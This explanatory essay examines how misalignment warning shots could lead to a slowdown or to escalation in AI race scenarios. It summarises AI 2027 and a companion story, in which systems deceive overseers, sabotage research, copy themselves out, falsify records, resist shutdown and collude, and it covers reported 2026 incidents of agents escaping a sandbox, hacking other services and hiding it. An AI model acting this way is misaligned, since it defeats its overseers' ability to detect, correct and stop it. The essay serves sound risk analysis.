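# Misalignment warning shots in AI race scenarios: what makes them lead to a slowdown or to escalation

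## What a misalignment warning shot is and how race scenarios use it

A misalignment warning shot is an incident or finding that reveals dangerous misalignment in an AI system while people can still respond to it. A system is misaligned when it pursues aims other than those its developers or users intended. For example, a programming assistant asked to make a piece of software pass its tests is misaligned in a small way if it deletes the tests, because it is pursuing a passing result without fixing the software. Such behaviour is mostly a nuisance. If an assistant copied itself to an outside computer during a routine trial and then gave its operators a false account of what it did, that would be a warning shot, provided the operators found out in time to act.

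Race scenarios are written stories and exercises in which rival states or companies compete to build the most capable AI first. Their outcome often depends on an event like this. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published one such story, *AI 2027*, about an American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The story splits into a race ending and a slowdown ending at a committee vote over evidence that OpenBrain's best system is misaligned.

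After the event, the front-runner must choose between continuing to rely on a system that may be working against its makers and stopping, which may let its rival catch up. How much stopping would hurt the front-runner's position depends on its lead, which is how far ahead of its closest rival it is in AI development, measured in time. If one company finishes a system in March and its nearest competitor finishes an equal one in May, the lead is two months.

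A pause is a halt in training or using certain AI systems, by one side or several. For example, the leading company might switch off the suspect system and train no successor until it knows what went wrong. A slowdown is continued development at a deliberately reduced pace, such as when the company goes back to an older, weaker model that it trusts and builds on that. Both shrink the company's lead if its rival keeps its old speed. A full pause uses up a two-month lead in two months, and a slowdown to half speed uses it up in four.

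### One log entry, four explanations

Suppose that at three in the morning, a monitoring program at an AI company flags a transfer. A research agent (an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself) has sent several hundred gigabytes of the company's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, to a rented server abroad. The engineers on duty have the agent's account name, a time and an address, which are consistent with at least four explanations of what happened.

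- The agent had come across plans to replace it and copied itself out. This is misalignment, and the transfer is a warning shot.
- An employee wanted to sell the weights and told the agent to send them. This is deliberate misuse, and the agent did as its user asked.
- A colleague mistyped the address in a backup script, and the agent ran the script. This is an ordinary software failure.
- Hackers working for a rival state hid an instruction in a document that the agent had to read, either to steal the weights or to frighten the company into shutting a good system down. This is sabotage.

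The log entry is the same in all of these cases. To tell them apart, the engineers need the instructions the agent received, its record of its own reasoning (if that record is faithful), the name of whoever rented the server, and a rerun of the situation to see whether the agent does it again. This work is called attribution, and it can take weeks. The remedy depends on the cause, and the company might have to retire the system, call the police, correct one line of code, or ask its government to deal with a foreign power.

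Something close to this happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. The Indian Express' *Did OpenAI’s AI agents go ‘rogue’?* (2026) recounts that the agents broke out of their closed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew that another company's AI was responsible. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident primarily as a security issue and later came to see it as a case of models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

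Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the words "rogue" and "loss of human control", according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. She attributed the behavior to faulty reward functions (the scoring rules that steer an AI's training) on a task that people had assigned. Her objection is a good reason not to describe the AI as rebelling, but a weaker reason to say it wasn't misaligned, because a faulty scoring rule is a common way for a system to acquire an aim that nobody intended. The Indian Express makes a similar distinction, defining a capability failure as being unable to complete the task and an alignment failure as completing it in a way that conflicts with what people expected.

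### Where the idea came from

The idea of a warning shot draws on an older image, the fire alarm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, based his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* on an experiment that the psychologists Latané and Darley published in 1968. They let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even once the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they were with two actors feigning apathy. Yudkowsky concluded that people hold back for fear of looking foolish. He argued that a fire alarm works by creating common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving.

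He predicted that nothing would do this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at all mental work. There would be smoke, but it "is always going to be arguable". He was writing about how near AGI is, and mentioned "shots across the bow" only in passing, to describe results such as the program AlphaGo's victory at the board game Go. In a reply, Grace (2021) restated his claim as one about whether any development would prove AGI to be a problem clearly enough to make open alarm socially acceptable, which is closer to how people now use the idea.

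In a March 2020 forum question titled *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?*, Kokotajlo defined a warning shot as an event that makes a substantial fraction of governments, AI researchers and other relevant people much more worried about existential risk from AI. He later set the bar at changing the minds of more than half of the sceptics. His example was an AI about as smart as a very smart politician that escapes, tries to take over the world and gets no further than North Korea. One commenter replied that the bar was too high, since by that standard COVID-19 would probably not count as a warning about worse pandemics. The commenter also expected plenty of smaller alarms, such as AI employees that embezzle funds and AI assistants that threaten their users.

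A year later, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) used the term differently, for cases in which people see and correct misaligned power-seeking in comparatively weak systems: lying to humans, breaking out of contained environments, getting unauthorised access to resources. Under Kokotajlo's usage, an event has to change minds to count as a warning shot, so whether warning shots change minds has a trivial answer. Carlsmith's definition describes the event and leaves the reaction open, so one can ask what determines how people react.

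People still use the term loosely. The EA Forum's reference entry defines a "warning shot" as a global catastrophe that lowers existential risk by raising concern, and a "warning sign" as anything else that raises concern, such as a persuasive book, but it notes that people use the terms interchangeably. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post, also counts misuse, such as a pandemic that someone causes with an AI's help. After the Hugging Face incident, the phrase appeared in general news coverage, including ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). Muncaster's (2026) headline, *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World*, attributed the phrase to OpenAI.

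### What varies from one warning shot to another

What happens next depends most on how conclusive the evidence is, who sees it, and whether it reveals anything about the rival's own AI.

The most conclusive evidence is an act on real computers, with logs, that engineers can reproduce. Statistical oddities and readings from tools that inspect a system's internal activity are the least conclusive, since each has a possible innocent explanation. Staged tests fall in between. Carlsmith expects researchers to try to provoke bad behaviour in an environment they control, but a sceptic can reply that they only got the behaviour they set out to provoke. Carlsmith also gives a reason to expect the clearest evidence early and from weak systems: a more capable system is better at foreseeing which of its attempts people would detect. A run of quiet months after an incident could therefore mean either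 that the developers fixed the problem or that the newer system avoids getting caught. In a 2020 question, Kokotajlo went further, claiming that only a narrow band of ability separates an AI too weak to scare anyone from one too strong to fail. The respondent disagreed, arguing that an AI can frighten people without taking over a country.

The effect of a warning shot also depends on who sees it. If only a safety team has the evidence, it can move only the people that team can persuade, and the company can still keep it quiet. A government that learns of it has options that no company has, from taking control of the project to calling the rival's leaders. Once the public knows, the rival knows too, and each side has to consider what the other knows. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, notes that people already interpret evidence of AI risk differently and asks which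 warning shots would matter to which decision-makers. An engineer might find a strange reading from inside the model more disturbing than a burst of hacking, while a defence minister might see the hacking ability as a weapon worth having.

In a race, what a warning shot shows about the rival's own AI may matter more than anything else. Carlsmith points out that safety-relevant properties can be correlated across developers who never coordinate, for example because alignment is equally hard for all of them. If both sides train their systems by similar methods, a fault in the method affects both. If one company's careless shortcut caused the warning shot, the other side learns little about its own systems.

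*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race to AGI, shows why this counts. A simplified version of the reasoning runs as follows. Let *W* be what the winner of the race gains, *S* what the loser keeps, and *D* the cost of an AI disaster, which would strike both sides whoever built the system. One side believes that its own AI would be safe with probability *q* and the rival's with probability *r*. If it wins, it expects *W* − (1 − *q*)*D*. If it loses, it expects *S* − (1 − *r*)*D*. The advantage of winning over losing is the difference:

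*W* − *S* + (*q* − *r*)*D*

A warning shot raises everyone's estimate of *D*. If the side trusts both systems equally, *q* equals *r*, so the last term is zero and the pressure to win doesn't change. If it trusts its own system more, a larger *D* makes winning more attractive, and the warning speeds up the race. An incident that seems specific to the leader's system has this effect on the rival because it lowers the rival's *r*.

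The result depends on there being only two outcomes, winning and losing. If there is a third, in which neither side builds the system, the danger no longer cancels out, because a joint halt avoids the harm (1 − *q*)*D* that comes with winning. A warning about both sides' systems then gives each side a reason to stop, as long as it expects the other to stop too. Similarly, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* allows that a warning shot severe enough to make regulators change the payoffs, for instance through liability rules, could work even though a warning shot alone would not.

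### What scenarios and exercises can and cannot show

Scenario writers fix some assumptions, such as the length of the lead or the speed of progress, and work out step by step what they think would follow. Readers can then see which assumption the outcome depends on. In *AI 2027*, the most advanced systems reason in a form that people cannot read. *AI 2027* says that if these systems still thought in mostly faithful English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be more optimistic. A reader who doubts that advanced systems will reason unreadably can see where they disagree with the story. A tabletop exercise serves the same purpose with live players, who act as officials or companies in a crisis and decide what to do. They may think of moves that a writer would miss. Running the exercise again with a lead of a year instead of two months can show whether the players'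 choices depended on the lead.

Neither method can show how likely any outcome is. A story with dozens of specific events is far less probable than any one of them, however plausible each seems. *AI 2027* calls itself one of many possible futures, and Scott Alexander, who wrote up much of it, described its pace in *Introducing AI 2027* as an "80th percentile fast scenario". The team wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them. They then returned to the branching point and asked what would most likely leave humans in control, and the answer became the slowdown ending. Because they chose that ending for its result, the two endings don't indicate the odds of a race or a slowdown. *AI 2027* adds that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation.

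Exercises also have weaknesses. Players lose nothing real by giving up a two-month lead, and the organisers decide how the AI behaves and how damning the evidence looks. About 25 tabletop exercises informed *AI 2027*, so agreement between its story and those exercises is not fully independent confirmation. *AI 2027* defends scenario writing by arguing that armed forces have good reasons to game out a war over Taiwan, and that concrete predictions let others check years later who was right. These are fair reasons to write scenarios, but they don't justify treating a count of scenario endings as evidence of what would happen. Evidence of what people actually do has to come from past crises and the agent incidents of 2026, which only partly resemble the imagined case.

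### The possible responses

A company or government that receives a warning shot during a race can stop development. It can also patch the fault and continue, but it may correct only the problems it can see. In Carlsmith's example, people penalise a system for lying, and the system learns to avoid only the lies they would detect. The company or government can conceal the incident while few people know about it, or blame its rival, sincerely or not, because sabotage is often a plausible explanation. A rival that hears of the incident may attack the project with malware or missiles before the system escapes or the leader gets further ahead. The two sides can also negotiate a joint pause or slowdown, but each needs some reason to think that the danger is real and that its own systems pose it too.

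## AI 2027: one leaked memo and two possible votes

In *AI 2027*, the ten people on the committee that oversees OpenBrain choose among these responses in October 2027 and split six to four. The scenario has two endings, one in which six members vote to carry on and one in which six vote to slow down. The vote count is a minor detail, and Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the team filled in such details knowing that each specific event was improbable. On the large matters, such as timing, misalignment and the government's involvement, the team wrote what it thought most likely.

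By the autumn of 2027, AI systems do most of OpenBrain's research. Kokotajlo and his colleagues measure the effect with a progress multiplier. At 10x, a company improves its methods for building AI as much in one week as its staff would in ten weeks without AI. In August the multiplier is 25x at OpenBrain and 10x at DeepCent. DeepCent is only two months behind, partly because Chinese agents stole an earlier OpenBrain model in February.

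### The memo and the hearing

In September OpenBrain starts using a new system, Agent-4, internally. About 300,000 copies run at about 50 times the speed of human thought, and the AI research progress multiplier rises to 50x. OpenBrain also relies on Agent-4 for its cybersecurity, because Agent-4 is a better hacker than any person. The narrator reveals that Agent-4 has aims the staff don't know about, roughly to keep doing AI research, gain influence and avoid shutdown. It plans to build its successor, Agent-5, to serve those aims instead of OpenBrain's written rules.

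The safety staff see only a series of odd results, each of which could be an ordinary quirk, but together they suggest that Agent-4 is working against the company. In an internal memo, the staff argue for shelving Agent-4 until they have run more tests and going back to the older Agent-3. Agent-3 would then design a successor that people can understand and trust, even if it is less capable. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind. In Lifland's retelling, the company decides to keep going.

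A whistleblower then gives the memo to the *New York Times*. Besides the misalignment, the article reports that OpenBrain's secret AI could help people make biological weapons, is unusually persuasive and could automate most white-collar jobs. Congress issues subpoenas, and many legislators want to stop AI, though for different reasons. One American in five names AI as the country's most important problem. European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AI and hold summits to demand a pause, joined by India, Israel, Russia and China. China's support probably doesn't help the case for a pause in Washington, since a country two months behind would want the United States to pause whether or not Agent-4 was dangerous.

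White House officials were uneasy before the leak because the speed of progress had repeatedly surprised them and they worried that OpenBrain was becoming too powerful. After the leak, they set up the Oversight Committee, made up of government representatives and company leaders. They also consider replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, but back off when employees protest.

The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are passing in weeks, that the whole project depends on Agent-4, and that continuing to trust it carries a serious chance of an AI takeover. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably by military force, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. Both options seem extreme to them. The chief executive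 pretends to be neutral and proposes, as a compromise, giving Agent-4 more safety training, monitoring it more closely, and continuing at almost full speed.

The compromise lets a committee member respond to the warning while giving up almost none of the lead. It fails if the retraining only teaches Agent-4 to hide its aims better.

### Six votes to continue

In the race ending, the committee votes to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain modifies Agent-4's written rules and briefly retrains it, and the warning signs disappear, but it remains misaligned. Agent-4 behaves more carefully to avoid confirming people's concerns, and continues to design Agent-5. When staff ask about its research, it claims that the work is too complicated for people to follow. The safety team becomes more suspicious and writes more memos, which the company ignores along with the earlier ones.

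Agent-5 comes into use in November. It can predict what evidence would make the committee stop and ensures that none appears. The committee, which has already decided that things are probably fine, gives it more autonomy.

DeepCent is now three months behind. China's leader fears that a superior American AI could bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have presented a case for misalignment that frightens him, so he offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause development. Most of the American public favours talks, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees.

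A month earlier, the case against slowing down was that DeepCent was only two months behind. DeepCent has since fallen further back, and the case is now that America is winning. People who want to continue can cite a short lead to argue that a pause is dangerous, or a growing lead to argue that it is unnecessary. AI 2027 puts the last plausible chance of human control in December, about two months after the vote.

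The two countries eventually sign a treaty written by their AI systems. China's newest model, DeepCent-2, is also misaligned, and in early 2028 it recognises that Agent-5 is doing what it would do itself. The two systems agree to support each other against the humans. Meanwhile, each warns its own country about the other country's weapons, and both countries arm. In 2029 the systems propose a peace deal under which America and China will replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. People on both sides believe Consensus-1 will serve both nations, but it serves the aims of the two systems that designed it, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

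### Six votes to slow down

The result would be reversed if two committee members voted differently. The slowdown ending attributes the vote to public pressure and the members' own fears of misalignment, but both are also present when the committee votes to continue. Kokotajlo and his colleagues kept the memo, the lead and the protests the same and changed only the result of the vote. This is a good way to trace what each vote would lead to, but it doesn't show what would sway a real committee.

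After this vote, *AI 2027* has OpenBrain keep Agent-4 running for a while under tighter control. The company locks the shared memory that the copies use to coordinate, so they must write to each other in English over an office messaging service. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers. Only about ten people at OpenBrain had real experience of the problem, so its expertise grows fivefold, and the newcomers are less prone to the staff's groupthink. The researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its earlier research and get lies that contradict each other. They work out that Agent-4 had made major discoveries about how AI systems work internally and hidden them to use in shaping its successor. OpenBrain then shuts it down.

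The committee had no such proof when it voted. It took a limited step on circumstantial evidence, which let people look for better evidence. The race ending contains the same lies, but the investigators never get the time or the staff to expose them.

OpenBrain restarts its older models and trains a new one, Safer-1, which reasons in readable English. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can follow its reasoning closely enough to catch any serious plotting. It speeds up research only 20x, compared with 70x for Agent-4.

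OpenBrain is still moving quickly. At 20x, it makes twenty months of ordinary progress in a month, twice DeepCent's rate in August. It loses ground mainly because it has given up its best model. OpenBrain spends October training a system weaker than the one it had in September, while DeepCent keeps going. By December the two companies have AIs of similar ability.

### How the race resumes

To protect the lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which lets him direct private industry, to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, about five times DeepCent's share.

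AIs now do all the AI research in both countries, so talented Chinese researchers can no longer make up for a shortage of chips. China's leaders fear that the United States will build a lead they can never close. They want both sides to slow down, and they consider war if they can't get that. Diplomats discuss several agreements, but the governments settle on none, and the United States tightens its controls on chip exports.

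Washington therefore sees OpenBrain giving up its lead for the sake of safety, while Beijing sees the American project stumble briefly and then collect half of the world's AI computing power. If the government had left OpenBrain's share at 20%, China might have seen the slowdown as restraint rather than a threat, but OpenBrain would have had much less computing power to make up the lost ground.

By January 2028 China's leaders know what happened with Agent-4 and suspect that their own model, DeepCent-1, has the same fault. They take the warning seriously but see no way to slow down without falling further behind. Hundreds of experts claim to have a quick way to make the system safe without weakening it much, and the government orders DeepCent to use one that everyone in the room finds convincing. DeepCent has less expertise in alignment than OpenBrain had the previous August.

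China's leaders also have no reason to expect America to stop if they do. OpenBrain's newest model, Safer-2, is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October, and it now has far more computing power.

In February OpenBrain's next system, Safer-3, works at 200x, against 150x for DeepCent-1. The President asks it for advice, and it sets out three strategies. America can hold back while China doesn't, and lose. It can race hard and hope to crush China, at the risk of nuclear war. Or it can make a deal that gives each side most of what it wants and allows more time for caution. After consulting the committee, the President chooses to race hard, under the slogan "We win, they lose". He hopes that China won't fight, and that if it does he can reach a deal before the war turns nuclear.

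In April some of OpenBrain's staff beg for more time before the company lets its AIs design more capable systems. The company refuses because DeepCent is close behind, the same argument the safety researchers heard in October. A June summit fails amid suspicion about China's AI. In July the two countries' AIs make a bargain much like the one in the race ending, again with a Consensus-1 to enforce it.

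This time the American system, now called Safer-4, is aligned. It reports the talks to the White House in full, while DeepCent-2 betrays China. In 2030 a bloodless coup planned by the AIs brings down the Chinese government, and countries join a world government under American control. Most people live very well. Whether they also govern themselves depends on whether the members of the Oversight Committee give up their control of the most powerful AIs. Kokotajlo and his colleagues find both outcomes plausible.

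The October vote, then, settles whether America's AI is aligned. It slows the race for a few months and doesn't end it.

### What the good ending depends on

Six things make the slowdown work out well:

- Someone leaks the memo.
- The public reacts strongly.
- OpenBrain has a lead that it can spend.
- The government can find more computing power.
- Agent-4 submits to being shut down.
- Researchers solve alignment within months.

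The team says that from the branching point on, it was guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans in most fields, which it compares to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. It concedes that the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment, and describes that ending as a best guess at how humanity might "muddle through" with luck, hard work and decent people winning power struggles. It endorses slowing down over racing but rejects many of the later choices. The team made its own recommendations afterwards. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its proposal to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, until 2040.

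*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the AI Futures Project's companion to its own *AI 2027*, makes two main changes: OpenBrain has two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. Comparing the stories gives some idea of which assumptions matter, but it doesn't isolate the effects of those changes, because the second story also makes alignment slightly easier and the American government somewhat more competent. The comparison is also limited because Lifland and Kokotajlo helped choose the second story's events.

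OpenBrain's leaders have the memo before the newspaper does, and they leave Agent-4 running. *AI 2027* also makes a leak difficult. In May OpenBrain sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety, for fear of whistleblowing, and in August the government wiretaps the staff. The memo still leaks in October. Without the leak, the White House, which was already worried, might have stepped in anyway, but it might not have learned about this evidence. The companion story also includes the leak, though it changes a great deal else.

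The companion story gives the public more to be angry about. A hospital network asks NeuroMorph's AI, Neuro-2, to update the software that dispenses medication. To make the software faster, Neuro-2 removes a rarely triggered safety check, and four intensive-care patients die of overdoses. Its records show that it had recognised the danger and hadn't told the engineers. NeuroMorph withdraws the product, and Congress requires AI companies to hand over their leading models for government testing. When the Agent-4 memo leaks months later, the public and the government are readier to act. The story concludes that releasing powerful AI early can alert a society to the danger.

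One reader who commented on AI Futures Project's scenario thought this was far too hopeful, saying that four deaths would make the news for a day and that it would take about 10,000 to change people's minds. The plot of *AI 2027* supports a more modest doubt, that public anger can force a hearing without deciding its outcome. Protest brings the memo to the committee in both endings, but in one of them the committee carries on anyway. A month later, most Americans want to negotiate with China, but the President declines.

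OpenBrain begins two months ahead of DeepCent and uses up the whole lead rebuilding its system. AI 2027 puts OpenBrain's American competitors about three to nine months behind it, so it can treat China as its main worry. In the companion story, the American competitors are one month behind, and the companies find it much harder to hold back. NeuroMorph responds to the hospital deaths by raising the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4% to 9%. It can't rule out that its next model is hiding its misalignment better, but it uses the model internally anyway because OpenBrain is pulling away. OpenBrain devotes 3% to safety and shows no sign of slowing down.

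However, close competition may make it easier for the government to stop one company, because the country can continue with the others. When the President orders OpenBrain to switch off Agent-4, the United States still has Elara-3, a strong model from Elaris Labs that looks more trustworthy. Switching companies would help little if all their systems had the same fault.

**Spare computing power.** In *AI 2027*, American companies hold 70% of the world's AI computing power and OpenBrain holds only 20%, so the government can still give OpenBrain much more. The transfer also requires the heads of five companies to accept token payments for their computers instead of suing, which they do in exchange for a place in the merged project. China has already put almost all of its computing power behind DeepCent, so it has almost nothing left to add when DeepCent-1 comes under suspicion in January. Only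 a side that has many chips and hasn't yet pooled them can slow down this way.

### A system that resists shutdown

In the slowdown ending, Agent-4 lies to its investigators but does nothing drastic when they decide to switch it off. *AI 2027* explains that Agent-4 doesn't try to escape in September because it has more to gain by staying: as long as it appears aligned, OpenBrain will give it more responsibility and let it design Agent-5. This reason no longer applies once the committee votes to slow down and locks the shared memory, because Agent-4 can then expect to lose its chance to build Agent-5.

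In his comments on AI Futures Project's scenario, Kokotajlo concedes that it is a flaw that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies". He thinks it would realistically find some way to resist, perhaps by escaping the data centre.

In the companion story, Agent-4 prepares for discovery before anyone confronts it. It helps run OpenBrain's security, so when Chinese hackers next try to steal a model, it lets them take a copy of itself and covers their tracks. At DeepCent, the copy meets Deep-1, another misaligned system, and the two start working together. OpenBrain knows nothing about this. A few days later the memo leaks, and the President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other for misalignment under government supervision.

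Elara-3 grows more confident that Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 has already altered its own records and points to anything suspicious in Elara-3's. Although the result is ambiguous, the human experts judge Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned, and the President decides that this is enough to shut it down. The government makes the safer choice on uncertain evidence, as the committee does in the slowdown ending, but it acts after a copy has left the country.

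China's experts rely on Deep-1 to interpret the American findings, and it steers them towards a different explanation, that the Americans shut Agent-4 down because it wouldn't serve their ambitions. DeepCent freezes its copies of Agent-4 as a precaution, but Agent-4 has already sent others to data centres around the world. In November it publishes its weights online and offers its services to the leaders of several dozen countries. It tells them that the United States is seeking permanent dominance and that they can't compete without Agent-4's help.

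The United States threatens trade restrictions against any country that runs Agent-4 and offers a share of its computing power to countries that don't. More than a dozen refuse and start using Agent-4. In December, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response. The United States retaliates against Iran but, on Elara-3's advice, goes no further.

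The AIs then negotiate a settlement in which the major powers publicly agree to shut down roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power for several months. The three systems also secretly divide the resources of outer space, with half going to China's AI, a quarter to Agent-4, and a quarter to Elara-3 to manage for America and its allies. The White House knows about the secret division and accepts it as the only way forward. Humanity survives but loses three quarters of the resources it might have had.

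So the same decision to shut down Agent-4 leads first to a crisis close to war and then to a general halt. The outcome differs from the slowdown ending mostly because Agent-4 escaped before anyone voted. Its escape gave other countries an AI they could use against the United States and a flattering reason to distrust the American warning, and it meant that a pause at OpenBrain could no longer contain the problem.

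Kokotajlo found the upheaval a little too fast and the grand treaty a little too optimistic. He added that this pattern often appears in the tabletop exercises his group runs. He also said that the United States might instead have kept racing and won, or a world war might have broken out. The story's author also considers it plausible that the treaty breaks down, and followed the version in which it holds largely because it was easier to work out.

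### Alignment in about three months

OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 in the autumn of 2027 and has an aligned system, Safer-2, by January. In the outline *AI 2027* gives, researchers train versions of Safer-1 in different ways and read each version's reasoning to see which goals took hold. They keep adjusting the training until the system adopts the intended goals instead of only appearing to. Safer-3 then uses a more powerful design whose reasoning Safer-2 can read but people can't. Each later system oversees the next in the same way.

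AIs do most of the thinking and all of the programming. AI 2027 estimates that hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to do the same work. Three months at 20 times the ordinary pace equals five years of progress, so the short timetable depends on getting honest work out of a system that is still misaligned. OpenBrain even has Agent-4 help train Safer-1, because it believes it can keep Agent-4 under control. If Agent-4 had sabotaged that work as it sabotaged earlier research, the safer line of models might have started with a hidden fault.

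OpenBrain also cannot be sure afterwards that it has succeeded. By the time it builds Safer-4 in April 2028, AIs have written most of the tests and most of the argument that the system is safe. The human researchers know that if they have missed something, they will find out too late.

In the companion story, aligned AI also arrives quickly, this time at Elaris Labs. Its author attributes this partly to being more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. The least bad outcomes in both stories therefore depend on a technical success that neither can show to be likely.

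In the AXRP interview, Lifland agreed that humanity gets luckier than it should in the slowdown ending. The team had first tried to write an ending that would still turn out well if two or three months were not enough to solve alignment. They couldn't find a version that seemed realistic, because a longer slowdown required geopolitical assumptions they found very hard to make.

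## Whether the evidence is strong enough to make anyone stop

The committee in *AI 2027* has only inconclusive evidence when it votes. Real companies and governments would probably have to decide on inconclusive evidence too, and a warning can become less persuasive in several ways before anyone acts on it.

### How a warning loses force

Suppose the managers of an AI company think there is a 5% chance that their newest model is dangerously misaligned. Their safety team then catches the model giving a false account of its own work. The managers guess that a dangerous model would have an 80% chance of doing this during testing, and a harmless but quirky one a 20% chance. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance that the model is dangerous becomes:

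(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17%

The finding more than tripled the estimate, but the odds are still almost five to one that the model is harmless. A researcher who wants to stop and a manager who wants to continue can both accept this figure.

The company then retrains the model, and the false accounts stop. Retraining would certainly fix a harmless quirk. Suppose it would also stop a dangerous model's false accounts 80% of the time, because the model would learn which lies people catch. The successful retraining then lowers the estimated chance that the model is dangerous only from 17% to about 14%. These numbers are invented, but a successful patch should reassure people much less than it usually does, because it can stop the false accounts whether the model is harmless or dangerous.

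Earlier alarms make the next one easier to dismiss. Someone who has been through five of them remembers that each time, worried colleagues wanted to stop, the company carried on, and everyone was fine. People can also look at the same logs and disagree about whether the incident was a warning shot or a small bug that engineers fixed in an afternoon.

Stopping is worthwhile if the chance of disaster multiplied by the harm exceeds the loss from stopping. At a 14% chance, the harm has to be more than about seven times that loss. A company that stops bears the whole loss itself, in sales and in its position against competitors, but it would share the harm of a disaster with everyone else. It can therefore have a selfish reason to continue at a level of risk where a government that counted everybody's losses would stop.

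### Why sceptics expect people to explain warnings away

Sceptics point to the COVID-19 pandemic, which killed many millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. If governments learn from disasters, they argue, this one should have led to restrictions on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Sceptics say that campaigners for restrictions achieved almost nothing and that governments kept funding the research. The argument assumes only that the pandemic showed everyone how bad an outbreak can be, not that the virus came from a laboratory.

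Sceptics regard this as an easy test, because governments fund many of the laboratories and could stop paying, and few people make money from the work. Stopping AI development would be harder, because it has enormous commercial interests behind it and the case that it could cause a catastrophe is more abstract. A government that fails to stop the laboratory work is therefore unlikely to stop AI development.

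The failure over pandemics may matter less if AI needs only modest government action. Another possibility is that the advisers who understood the problem were too junior in 2021 and will have more influence next time. Sceptics of this second argument ask why sensible advisers should be so much more influential in twenty years than they were after a pandemic.

Developers might also keep using a model after it tries to escape. Suppose a company catches its best model trying to copy itself to an outside server, and that the model is doing much of the company's research by then. Some employees will point out that models often do strange things, or that this one may have been imitating the science fiction in its training data. Engineers try for several days to reproduce the attempt and fail. The company adds a monitor, trains the model against the behaviour and turns it back on. This could happen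 without anyone being reckless, if people find the innocent explanation a little more plausible because the alternative would mean giving up the model's work.

An alarming incident can even increase investment, since it shows how powerful the technology has become.

### Why others expect a visible incident to work

COVID-19 is only one case, and governments have responded strongly to other threats. The United States reorganised much of its security policy after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Governments and companies fixed date bugs in their computers before the year 2000. Under the Nunn–Lugar programme, the United States helped secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. It also tracks asteroids, although none has destroyed a city.

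Governments are probably more likely to act on a warning if the harm is sudden, if the people in charge feel personally at risk, and if someone has already worked out what to do. The pandemic threatened politicians personally, but it unfolded over years and people disagreed about the remedy. An AI incident could be more sudden, but it is less clear that a workable response would be ready, which is a reason to prepare one in advance.

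Optimists also dispute the record on pandemics. About $30 billion for pandemic preparedness was cut from President Biden's Build Back Better plan. Supporters had enough influence to get the money onto the agenda but not enough to protect it from competing demands. Smaller sums still got through, and some people working on policy in Britain found the government surprisingly willing to listen. Campaigners often allow six to ten years for a major law, so a failure after two years is weak evidence that they will never succeed.

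Sceptics reply that AI is a harder problem than any of these. Nuclear weapons need scarce uranium and machinery that is difficult to build, and they earn no money. AI is profitable at every step up to some dangerous threshold, and nobody knows where that threshold is. These differences are a good reason to doubt that one incident would produce a lasting worldwide ban. They are a weaker argument against a temporary halt, which a few companies could carry out by themselves.

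Some people hoped that a warning shot might persuade the leading developers to slow down even if no law changed, giving safety researchers a couple of extra years. Others doubted that researchers would react at all. During the debate, one prediction market gave a 7% chance that a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028.

### The July attack and the first pauses

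Both sides could check their predictions against the events of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name. METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, investigated afterwards and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), agents involved in the summer's hacks also tried to hide what they had done.

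OpenAI took the incident seriously enough to halt work in two ways, which it describes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. It immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, and then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for succeeding at a task) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

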